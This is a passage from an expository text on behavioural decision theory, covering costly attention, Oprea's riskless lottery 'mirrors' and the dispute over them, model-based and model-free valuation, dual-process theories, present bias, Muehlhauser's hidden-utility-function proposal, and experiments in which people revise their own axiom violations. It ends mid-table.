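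### Costly attention and the logit choice rule

In the noise model, the person chooses using whatever impression they get. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay asked in 2015 what happens if people can sharpen that impression by attending more closely. They assumed that attention lowers utility in proportion to the information gained, measured by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The derivation is short for two options, A and B.

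Let q be how often the person takes A across all the situations they might be facing, and let P be how often they take it in the present one. If they learn nothing, they can't adapt to the situation, and P equals q. Making P differ from q takes information, at a cost of

λ[P ln(P/q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − q))],

where λ is the price of attention. The person chooses P to maximise P·u(A) + (1 − P)·u(B) minus this cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives

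ln(P/(1 − P)) = (u(A) − u(B))/λ + ln(q/(1 − q)).

If the options look equally good before the person examines them, q is one half and the last term is zero. The odds of choosing A are then exponential in the utility difference, which is the logit choice rule. With λ = 2 and a difference of 4, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the person picks A 88% of the time. If attention takes twice as much effort (λ = 4), they pick it 73% of the time.

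The derivation gives a reason why the logit chooser in the common-ratio example above picked the better option less reliably once the experimenter had divided the probabilities by four. This division also cut the utility difference between the options to a quarter, which justified giving the choice less attention.

The choice rule derived from costly attention also weights each option by how often the person chooses it overall, which the ordinary logit rule does not. Suppose the person has good reason to expect A to be worse and chooses it only 20% of the time overall. With λ = 2 and the same utility difference of 4 in A's favor, the odds of choosing A fall to about 1.85 to 1, or 65%. An observer who applied the ordinary rule would infer a utility difference of only 1.2. Researchers who use the logit rule to infer someone's goals therefore need to know, or assume, what the person expected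 to find. The exponential form also depends on measuring information by entropy, and other measures of the cost of attention lead to other curves.

### Lotteries without the risk

If imprecise or inattentive valuation causes the fourfold pattern, the pattern should also appear when people value something that carries no risk but whose value is hard to work out. Ryan Oprea, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, designed an experiment to test this.

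He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing, and the participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. The "deterministic mirror" of this lottery has the same boxes, but the participant receives the average of all 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Whatever someone's attitude to risk, the mirror is worth $22.50, and any other valuation is an error that can cost them money.

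In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors in two separate blocks, whose order was randomised. For most tasks they worked down a list, choosing in each row between the boxes and a sure amount that rose in steps of $1. The row at which they switched gave their valuation. They received $6 for taking part and had a 20% chance of also being paid according to one of their choices.

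The lottery valuations showed the usual fourfold pattern, and the mirror valuations were almost the same. The median participant gave identical answers to both versions of all 12 tasks. When Oprea added up the deviations from expected value, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

Two of the tasks measured loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses. Half of the boxes held a loss, such as $10, and half held a gain that increased from row to row. Participants chose between the boxes and $0. A cautious person might reasonably turn down a lottery with an even chance of winning $16 or losing $10, but turning down the mirror version means giving up a certain $3. Participants turned down mirrors like this too, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

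The same people tended to show the anomalies in both lotteries and mirrors, and the strength of the pattern in one had a correlation of 0.62 with its strength in the other. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors and only 14% as showing it in lotteries alone, as people would if their choices expressed a taste for or against risk. Three quarters reported using identical or mostly similar strategies for the two. In both lotteries and mirrors, the pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions, did badly on a short reasoning test or doubted their own answers.

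Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea suspects that many people decide early on not to make the effort to set the problem up properly, and settle for a rough impression. In a further experiment, 113 students received more training and five times the payments. The fourfold pattern shrank in both lotteries and mirrors, as resource rationality would predict if larger stakes make thinking more worthwhile. Its strength in mirrors relative to lotteries also fell, to 82%, and that of loss aversion fell to 54%. The experiment changed the stakes, the training and the participants all at once, so it's unclear which mattered.

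Oprea also had another 100 people state their valuations by a different standard method instead of working down a list. Changing the method affected the answers about four times as much as removing risk did, which raises doubts about how far such valuations can be trusted. He concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of systematic mistakes, and that theories built on these patterns should not be used to judge people's welfare.

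### Confusion, carelessness and the choice of average

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, blame the experiment's design instead. Before starting, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about 100 boxes, half holding $16 and half empty, under each payment rule. Three quarters got at least one wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

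Uri Simonsohn, one of the four critics, develops the argument on the research methods blog Data Colada. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did so. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes. This share is much higher, perhaps because Sohn counted differently. Sohn attributes the anomalies in mirrors mainly to these participants choosing at random.

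Random choices can look like probability weighting. Suppose 70% of participants value every mirror correctly and the other 30% pick a row at random, for an average of $12.50. The group's mean valuation of the $2.50 mirror is then 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50, and its mean for the $22.50 mirror is $19.50. The person in the earlier example who pulled probabilities towards 0.5 set the same prices, but nobody in this group distorts probabilities that way, and the median participant values both mirrors correctly.

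*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) shows that the switch from means to medians, more than the removal of people who made errors, makes the effect disappear. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still departs from expected value in the direction of prospect theory in every task (p < 0.001 for each). About three quarters of all deviations go in that direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors is much the same as in the full sample. Oprea calls the median a "knife's edge" statistic here because a small change in the data could move it away from zero.

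Oprea also disputes that most participants were confused. The questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each wrong answer before going on. The error rate on the three relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of participants gave answers on all three that suggest they took a mirror for a lottery. People who made more errors in training also showed stronger anomalies in the lotteries, which can't come from mistaking a mirror for a lottery. He thinks training errors mostly reflect low effort.

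Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends the critics' use of medians. Oprea's "knife's edge" was the median of all the tasks pooled, whereas the critics reported a separate median for each task. When the critics redrew the sample 150 times, most of the mirror medians didn't change. The means describe hardly anyone's valuation. For the mirror worth $2.50, only about 3% of the error-free participants gave a valuation close to the mean.

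Simonsohn has the stronger argument on the narrow question of how a typical careful participant values a mirror. Oprea is right that the remaining errors lean in one direction, but that is weak evidence of a shared mental shortcut. Somebody who picks a row at random for the $2.50 mirror will overvalue it about nine times in ten, because most of the list lies above $2.50. Random answers would also produce a correlation between valuations of lotteries and mirrors, since a person who is inattentive to one is probably inattentive to the other.

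In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that casual answers that drift towards the middle of the list are among the shortcuts he built the mirrors to detect, so what Simonsohn calls measurement error is his result. If people value lotteries just as casually, economists have been mistaking carelessness for attitudes to risk. The dispute then depends on whether participants in earlier experiments were as careless. Only 3% of them were incoherent, compared with 21% in Oprea's studies, so carelessness can explain far less of the older evidence than of his own.

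Simple choices between two options avoid the problem, because random answers to them pull the results towards 50% instead of creating a pattern. In Wu's experiment of this kind, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not when they faced mirrors, although only half of them took the lottery with a 10% chance. Ferdinand Vieider, however, found that choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) found little similarity between risky and riskless choices once participants understood which was which, a result closer to Wu's.

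### What the mirrors can show about risk

Peter Wakker, who wrote a standard textbook on prospect theory, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but objects to what Oprea infers from this. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented their theory as an account of rational tastes. In 1979 they wrote that the departures from expected utility it describes must lead to unacceptable consequences. They also based the value function on general principles of perception, which apply to brightness and temperature as much as to money. If they were right, the same curves should appear in choices without risk.

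Much of the disagreement comes from the word "preference". Oprea uses it for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, while economists commonly mean revealed preference. In Oprea's sense, the claim that anomalies are not risk preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky already thought. Wakker argues that the claim is false in the common sense, because people do show these anomalies when they choose between lotteries, whatever the reason, and a risk preference that has the same causes as other preferences is still a risk preference. Oprea says he never meant to reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. He wanted to support one old interpretation, that the theory describes the shortcuts people take, over another, that it describes their tastes.

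Wakker also rejects the advice to leave prospect theory out of judgements about welfare. In 2001 he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto used the theory to correct for probability weighting in people's answers and recover their underlying preferences. If the weighting is an error, an observer needs to describe it accurately to remove its effect.

A weaker version of Oprea's claim survives these objections. Some people do misvalue a sum they are certain to receive in the way prospect theory describes, so an observer can't treat a curve fitted to average valuations as a measure of attitudes to risk. How much of the curve comes from error is unsettled. The 97% figure doesn't measure this, and Oprea denies that the error rate in mirrors can be used as the error rate in lotteries.

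Even the careful minority who value every mirror correctly could be making errors with lotteries, so their lottery valuations are not conclusive evidence of their tastes. Working out that the boxes average $22.50 is enough to value the mirror, but to value the lottery they must also decide how much the risk bothers them, and they may fall back on a rough impression. Oprea cites experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which overbidding was 20 percentage points less common when the same problem involved no risk.

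Carelessness alone can't explain all of the older results, since random answers would not by themselves have reversed the majority in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. A systematic pull towards a prior can produce that reversal, as the worked example showed, and so can a real liking for certainty. The choices alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart, but researchers could, for instance, also test whether the reversal weakens when people have more time or are surer of their answers.

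## Automatic and deliberate valuation

Noise and inattention distort a single valuation of an option, but a person can also have two valuations of the same option that disagree. This happens because the brain can work out what something is worth quickly from past experience or more slowly by looking ahead.

### Stored values and calculated values

Researchers who study learning call these model-free and model-based valuation. In model-free valuation, a person keeps one number for each action, a running estimate of how well it has turned out, and looks the number up when they need it. After each experience they adjust it:

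Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)].

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward the person has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the reward is higher than the stored value, the stored value rises by α times the difference.

In model-based valuation, the person uses what they know about the world to work out where each action leads. If action a can have several results s, its value is

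V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s),

where P(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and u(s) is how much the person values s now. This is the expected utility formula, with an action in place of a lottery.

Suppose someone orders a latte every morning. Each latte is worth 10 to them, their learning rate is 0.2, and the latte's stored value starts at 0. It rises to 2 after the first latte, 3.6 after the second and 8.9 after the tenth. They have also ordered tea often enough for its stored value to reach 6, which is what tea is worth to them. Then a doctor tells them they have become intolerant to milk. A latte now means a day of stomach cramps, which they value at −5.

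The calculated value of ordering a latte drops to −5 at once, well below that of tea. The stored value is still 8.9, because the person hasn't drunk a latte since the diagnosis. If they order from stored values in the morning rush, they will ask for the latte they no longer want. One bad experience lowers the stored value only to 8.9 + 0.2 × (−5 − 8.9) = 6.1, which is still above that of tea. After a second bad experience, it falls to 3.9 and they switch to tea.

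Psychologists call this change in an outcome's worth devaluation. An observer who sees the person order a latte when hurried and tea when unhurried will record both latte ≻ tea and tea ≻ latte, although the person's utilities have not changed since the diagnosis. The hurried order is an implicit choice. It is also a mistake, because the person would withdraw it if they remembered the cramps.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain why a brain might use both methods. Calculation makes good use of limited experience, but the tree of future possibilities quickly becomes too large to search. Stored values are available immediately but become accurate only after many experiences. Calculation might therefore dominate when a person is new to a choice, and stored values later. If so, outdated values will cause the most trouble in the choices people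 have made most often.

### The two-step task

Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals which method a person has used, because both usually favour the same action. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that distinguishes the two methods. Seventeen adults each completed 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, they first had two seconds to choose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30%. They then chose between two options on that screen, each of which paid money with a probability that drifted slowly between 25% and 75%.

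Suppose the first character leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and the second character does the reverse. A participant picks the first character, lands on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free chooser raises the stored value of the first character, so they will tend to pick it again. A model-based chooser raises their estimate of the value of the blue screen, which the second character reaches more often. If that estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.60 while the pink screen stays at 0.50, the first character is worth 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53 and the second is worth 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57, so the model-based chooser should switch to the second.

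The participants' choices showed both patterns. They tended to repeat choices that had led to a reward, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether the usual screen had appeared. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which people choose by a weighted average of the two values. The median participant weighted stored values at 61% and calculated values at 39%. With these weights, the latte in the example would be worth 0.61 × 8.9 + 0.39 × (−5) = 3.5, so the person would order tea. They would order the latte only if calculated values were weighted below about 21%.

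Later work casts doubt on the 61%. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions and found little if any simple model-free influence on their choices. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the same researchers' summary of this work, explains that a participant who plans ahead but misunderstands the task can look like someone who mixes the two methods. The researchers found ample evidence that participants do misunderstand it.

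Participants also have little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which model-based choice earns no more than model-free choice in the original task, so a person who skips the calculation saves effort without earning less. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, report that people can know how a task works without using that knowledge to choose. The balance between model-based and model-free choice may also vary, since Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, conclude that the demands of the environment guide it.

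The task measures how much its structure affects a person's next choice, which doesn't establish that people pursue things they no longer want. Devaluation experiments test that directly, and after long training animals often keep working for a reward they no longer want. The effect is harder to produce in humans. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried to train such habits in five experiments and failed each time. People surely have habits outside the laboratory, but the evidence doesn't support attributing a fixed share of human choices to stored values.

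### Intuitive defaults and reflective intervention

Dual-process theories in psychology draw a broader distinction, between intuition and reflection. Kahneman's theory, the best known, is default-interventionist, as is the one in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013). In such theories, intuition quickly supplies a default answer, which reflection may or may not change. Other theorists think the two processes run in parallel and compete.

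Evans and Stanovich define reflective thinking by its heavy use of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and by its ability to represent hypothetical situations. Intuitive processes need no working memory and run automatically once triggered. Speed, consciousness and accuracy often correlate with one type or the other, but they aren't part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich reject the common beliefs that intuition always causes the biases, that reflection always gives the right answer, and that a fast answer must be intuitive. They have also dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2", because intuition covers many separate processes, including inborn reactions, habits and skills that became automatic with practice. Model-free valuation would be one of these processes.

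If the theory is right, an observer who sees only a choice can't tell whether the person reflected and approved the default or never reflected. Response times only partly solve this, since either process can produce quick answers. The economist Francesco Cerigioni has proposed separating automatic from conscious choices by how similar each situation is to earlier ones.

De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges what he calls the exclusivity assumption, that intuition cannot produce the answers theorists credit to reflection. In one of his examples, a person wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% compared with 9%, but many people choose the large one because it contains more red marbles. Dual-process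 theorists have usually explained this by saying that people must reflect to compare the proportions, and that most don't bother.

If the better answer depended on reflection, preventing reflection should make it much rarer. Early experiments with deadlines and memory tasks often showed this effect, but later ones frequently did not. In a 2019 meta-analysis of choices between keeping money and sharing it, the psychologist David Rand found that limiting deliberation raised the share of cooperative choices by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Bence Bago and De Neys asked people to answer reasoning problems twice, first against a deadline while remembering a pattern, then without limits. Many of those who ended with the correct answer had already given it the first time.

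De Neys also sees a logical problem with the idea that only reflection can produce the better answer. People would have to reflect before they could notice that this answer conflicts with their intuition, so the conflict couldn't be what prompts them to reflect. He suggests that people have several intuitions at once, some of them correct, and begin to deliberate when none is clearly stronger than the rest.

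These results don't show that reflection is useless. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, points out that tasks which set two processes against each other reveal little about what either could do alone. A dual-process theorist could also fall back on the weaker claim that reflection makes some answers more likely without being necessary for them. But this claim is less useful for inferring preferences. If the same preference can appear in both fast and slow choices, an observer can't sort choices by speed and treat each group as the product of a separate set of preferences.

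### One process, stopped early or late

Automatic and deliberate valuation may be a single process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their model looks much like the single-process theory they oppose. Mathematical models of evidence accumulation show how one process could produce fast choices that differ from slow ones.

In the simplest of these models, a person compares A and B by gathering noisy impressions of which is better. The running total drifts towards A at a rate v, proportional to the difference in utility, and the person chooses A if the total reaches a threshold h, or B if it reaches −h. If the random variation has variance σ² per second, the probability of choosing A is

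1 / (1 + exp(−2vh/σ²)).

This is the logit choice rule again, with the threshold setting how reliable the choice is. With v = 0.5, σ = 1 and a threshold of 2, the person chooses A 88% of the time. If a deadline makes them lower the threshold to 1, they choose A 73% of the time. They contradict themselves more often when rushed, but their fast and slow choices come from the same utilities.

Lowering the threshold only makes choices more random. To explain why a rushed person leans towards a particular option, such as the tastier snack, the model needs an assumption about attention. Suppose chocolate beats an apple by 2 points for taste and loses by 3 for health. If taste comes to mind first, the total moves towards chocolate until the person starts to think about health, and then moves back towards the apple at a net rate of 1. A hurried person will often choose the chocolate before thinking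 about health, while someone with more time will usually take the apple.

*Choosing, fast and slow*, a talk, presents behavioural and brain data on a model of this type, in which people sample some attributes before others. The model may explain findings about altruism, risk and self-control that researchers had taken as evidence for two processes, though the talk also treats some of the model's features as support for parts of dual-process theory. If a single process produces both fast and slow choices, an observer can more easily combine them as evidence about one set of utilities, provided that the observer knows what the person attended to and in what order. But even with a single process, the person who reached for the chocolate may wish they had waited.

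### Haste, distraction and inconsistency

If automatic valuation causes people's violations, they should commit more of them when they are rushed, distracted or inclined to go with their first answer. The evidence that they do is mixed.

Michael Kirchler and colleagues (2017) tested time pressure in financial choices with more than 1,700 people in three countries. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait at least 7 or 20 seconds. The rushed group took fewer risks with gains and more with losses, although the result for gains was weaker. The researchers estimated random error separately, which showed that the shift was more than extra noise. Time pressure therefore strengthened a pattern described by prospect theory, as the noisy valuation account would predict if people rely more on their prior when rushed.

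Stamos, Bruyneel and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual-Process Model of Economic Decision Making*, measured inconsistency by the money it wastes. For example, a shopper with $120 faces prices of $12 for X and $8 for Y, and buys 8 X and 3 Y, although 3 X and 8 Y would have cost only $100. When the two prices swap, the shopper spends $120 on 3 X and 8 Y, although the first basket would now cost $100. The shopper has wasted $40 by spending $240 on two baskets that could have been bought for $200. No utility function fits these purchases if more of either good is better, because each basket would have to be better than the other.

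Students in the experiments divided a budget among chocolate, crisps, carrots and raisins at 12 sets of prices. In one experiment, 67 students did this once when hungry and once after a meal, a week apart. In another, 64 students did it once while remembering eight different consonants and once while remembering a single letter repeated eight times. Hunger and the harder memory task were meant to make people rely on intuition. Both led the students to choose more of the unhealthy snacks.

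| Experiment | Waste, intuitive session | Waste, deliberate session | Waste, sessions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry or fed | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Hard or easy memory task | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The combined figure uses six choices from each session, so all three figures are based on the same number of choices. In control groups who faced the same conditions twice, combining the sessions made no significant difference. People were therefore about as consistent in one state as in the other, and much of the waste appeared when Stamos and colleagues treated both sets of choices as if one chooser had made them.

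Hunger is a poor test of deliberation because a hungry person has good reason to value crisps more, and an observer who pools the two sessions ignores that change. The memory experiment avoids this objection, but its result is less secure. Combining the sessions added about 2.5 percentage points of waste in the main group and 0.9 in the control groups (p = 0.037).

Deliberation can even make preferences less consistent. Stamos and colleagues cite four studies by Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely in which deliberating more led to more violations of transitivity. They also cite work by Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis in which people who deliberated more had less stable attitudes to products. One possible explanation is that people who search for reasons find different ones each time.

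The cognitive reflection test measures how readily people question their first answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shane Frederick, who introduced the test in 2005, found that high scorers were more patient about money and more willing to gamble for gains. These results don't directly show whether high scorers' choices are more consistent. In 2016 Ola Andersson and colleagues showed that the apparent link between cognitive ability and willingness to take risks can come from random errors. Such errors make people look cautious on some lists of choices and bold on others, and people with lower ability made more of them. Scores on tests like this therefore seem to predict how noisy someone's choices are better than their taste for risk.

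### Choices that reverse over time

Preferences can also conflict when the same person looks at the same options on different dates. Economists traditionally assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, so that each day of delay multiplies utility by the same factor δ. Someone who discounts in this way will never reverse a plan merely because its date has come closer. David Laibson's 1997 work on saving popularised a model with one more number, β, between 0 and 1. At any moment, the person maximises

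u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is today's utility, u₁ is tomorrow's and so on. Everything that isn't immediate loses a further fraction of its value, which economists call present bias.

Suppose β = 0.8 and δ = 1, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility on the day it arrives. A payment of $100 today is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 0.8 × 110 = 88, so the person takes the $100. Between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the values are 80 and 88, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is immediate and its value rises to 100, while the $110 is still worth 88, so the person takes the $100 instead of waiting as planned.

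The two answers given today violate none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because $110 tomorrow and $110 in 31 days are different outcomes. But today's plan conflicts with the choice on day 30. An observer can fit a utility function to either, and needs further grounds for deciding which one reflects what the person wants. An observer who leaves out β may infer the wrong goals from the choice on day 30.

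In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found reversals of this kind when they offered snacks to employees in Amsterdam. The employees first chose a snack for a particular time the following week. Among those who weren't hungry and expected not to be hungry then, 26% chose something unhealthy, such as chocolate. When the snacks arrived, the experimenters let people choose again, and about 70% took an unhealthy one. Among people choosing for a time when they expected to be hungry, 78% of those already hungry picked an unhealthy snack in advance, compared with 56% of the others. So people's present appetite partly determined what they chose for the following week.

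People who restrict their own future choices provide stronger evidence of a self-control problem than people who reverse a plan, who may simply have changed their minds. In an experiment published in 2022 with about 2,000 American adults, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants an app that let them set daily limits on their future use of social media and other tempting apps. Nobody paid these participants to set limits, but they cut their use of the tempting apps by about 16% over 12 weeks. Using a model with habit formation and present bias, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Unlike the 16%, which is an experimental result, the 31% also depends on the model, including the assumption that the plans people make in advance reveal what they really want.

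Experiments with money are harder to interpret. Someone who receives $100 today needn't spend it today, so their choice of payment date may reflect their bank balance or their trust in the experimenter. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that much of the impatience in these experiments comes from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth.

Suppose a person's true monthly discount factor is 0.96, with no present bias. A payment of $100 is then worth $96 if it comes in a month and about $61 if it comes in a year. Because the person is unsure of these values, they average each one with $50, half the payment, giving their calculation a weight of 0.7 and the $50 a weight of 0.3. People in the noise model pull probabilities towards a prior in much the same way. The person therefore values the payment at 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 50 = $82 after a month and at $58 after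 a year. They seem to discount by 18% for the first month, but by an average of only about 4.5% a month over the year.

The same person also reverses their preference in the way the β–δ model predicts. They know exactly what $100 today is worth, but they value $110 tomorrow at about $93, so they take the $100. When both payments are delayed by another 30 days, they are unsure about both. They value the $100 at about $82 and the $110 at about $90, so they choose the $110. These choices alone don't show whether the person craves immediate money or has trouble valuing delayed payments.

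To separate the two, Enke, Graeber and Oprea used a riskless device like Oprea's mirrors. They replaced each delay with a rule that shrank the payment by a fixed percentage a stated number of times, and immediately paid whatever was left. Participants valued these payments almost as they valued delayed ones, with value falling steeply at first and more slowly later. The pattern was stronger among people who contradicted themselves or doubted their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems harder. The criticism of Oprea's mirrors applies here too, since careless answers that drift to the middle of a list would have similar effects.

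The argument is persuasive for experiments in which people price delayed money, but it explains much less of the behaviour with snacks and phones. People can choose an apple for next week without calculating a discount factor, and someone who merely finds delays confusing has no reason to lock their own phone.

### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

If automatic valuation can mislead people about what they want, an observer might find more orderly preferences by removing its influence. Luke Muehlhauser proposed an approach of this kind in 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute, a research organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser hoped neuroscience could help identify those wants.

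Muehlhauser drew on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes how valuations from model-based, model-free and Pavlovian systems together determine choice. The Pavlovian system makes people automatically approach signs of reward and withdraw from signs of harm, whether or not the movement helps. Muehlhauser suggested that people might, on reflection, endorse the model-based valuations and reject the others as approximations that take less computation. Humans might then have a "hidden" utility function that would be visible in their choices if the two simpler systems didn't interfere. He offered this tentatively, and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

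Yudkowsky worried that love and friendship might turn out to belong to the rejected systems. Several commenters on the proposal raised related objections. One noted that much of people's enjoyment may come from instinctive or habitual activity, so they might want a world built to suit their plans but dislike living in it. Another argued that evolution acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so the model-based system might undervalue something because another system reliably makes up the difference. Removing that other system would then leave a distorted set of values.

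Commenters also doubted that the two systems are distinct enough to separate, and brain scans by Daw and colleagues support this doubt. The researchers expected a learning signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to reflect only model-free values. It reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched the participants' choices. Some methods of valuation fall between the two. For example, a person can store predictions of which situations tend to follow which, and combine them with the current value of those situations. Someone who does this adapts immediately when rewards change, but slowly when the sequence of events changes.

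Three years after the chapter that Muehlhauser used, Dayan himself helped revise the account of the Pavlovian system. Dayan and Berridge discuss an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled a squirt of sweet liquid into the mouth, and another a squirt of liquid three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to avoid the salt lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats eagerly approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again.

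A cached value would have remained negative, so this Pavlovian response depended on knowledge of what the lever predicted and on the body's current needs. Dayan and Berridge therefore call it model-based. They also point out that a planner relying on memories of the salt would have had only unpleasant ones. An observer who dismissed the Pavlovian valuation as crude would have ignored the valuation that matched the rats' new need.

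Even perfectly separating the automatic and deliberate systems wouldn't guarantee consistent choices. The model-based formula specifies how to combine utilities and probabilities, but not where the utilities come from. Someone who plans many steps ahead but gives extra weight to immediate rewards can still reverse the plan later. The people who violated independence in the Allais problem were answering a written question with every probability stated. They had never received the sums involved, so no history of rewards from those options could have left them with misleading stored values.

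As one commenter noted, an observer can always contrive some utility function to fit past behaviour, so Muehlhauser needs one that also predicts new choices and that the person would accept as their own. The latte drinker's model-based value passes this test, because they would reject the stored value as out of date as soon as they remembered the diagnosis. If the doctor had been wrong about the milk, the stored value would have been the better guide.

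## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Researchers can try the latte drinker's test on real people by showing them what their choices imply and seeing whether they revise those choices. A reconsidered choice is one that a person keeps or revises after seeing their earlier choices again, usually with the conflict between them pointed out. If people mostly revise, their violations of the axiom were mostly mistakes, and an observer has a reason to rely on the corrected choices rather than the originals. If they mostly don't, they may reject the axiom, may not have understood it, or may not care enough to change anything. Experimenters have run such tests since the 1960s, and their results disagree.

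### Savage's correction and the first tests

Savage first answered Allais's questions at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, and chose A and D. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, published two years later, he explained why he had changed his mind. He pictured each option as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes used earlier, in millions of francs, his table looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
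|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, so Savage looked only at the first eleven tickets, where A matches C and B matches D. He preferred the smaller prize for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of the larger one, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he granted that in one sense a subjective preference can't be an error.

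The table shows that A and D conflict, but not which to give up. Someone who preferred the 10-in-11 chance would keep D and switch from A to B. Savage was also an unusual subject, because he was defending a theory that contained the axiom he had violated.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave other people choices in which they were likely to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. But it is easy to agree with an expert on decision-making when talking to one. In a 1974 experiment, Slovic and Tversky gave Savage's argument to people who had violated the sure-thing principle and an argument for Allais's position to people who had obeyed it. Few people changed their answers, and the most common pattern was still to violate the principle. However, the prizes were imaginary, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

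These experimenters gave people arguments about the particular problem they faced. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, point out that someone can accept an argument about one problem without accepting the axiom in general. They also thought people might revise their choices out of embarrassment when an authority explains their error, so they had people choose their own rules first.

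### Rules chosen in advance

Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for them. Participants decided whether to have each rule applied or to make the choice themselves, and this decision could determine their payment.

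To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a "control" version of each axiom with the conclusion reversed. Under the control version of transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C instead of A. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time.

They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to produce as many violations as possible. Wanting to follow an axiom evidently didn't help people to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference small enough to be chance.

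Finally, participants saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. For example, someone might have chosen a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but chosen the 40% chance of $6 over the 20% chance of $10 when the $7 lottery was missing. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice among the others. The screen showed both choices beside the rule and explained what the participant would have chosen under it. Participants could change either choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything unchanged.

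| Rule | Conflicts | Left as it was | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
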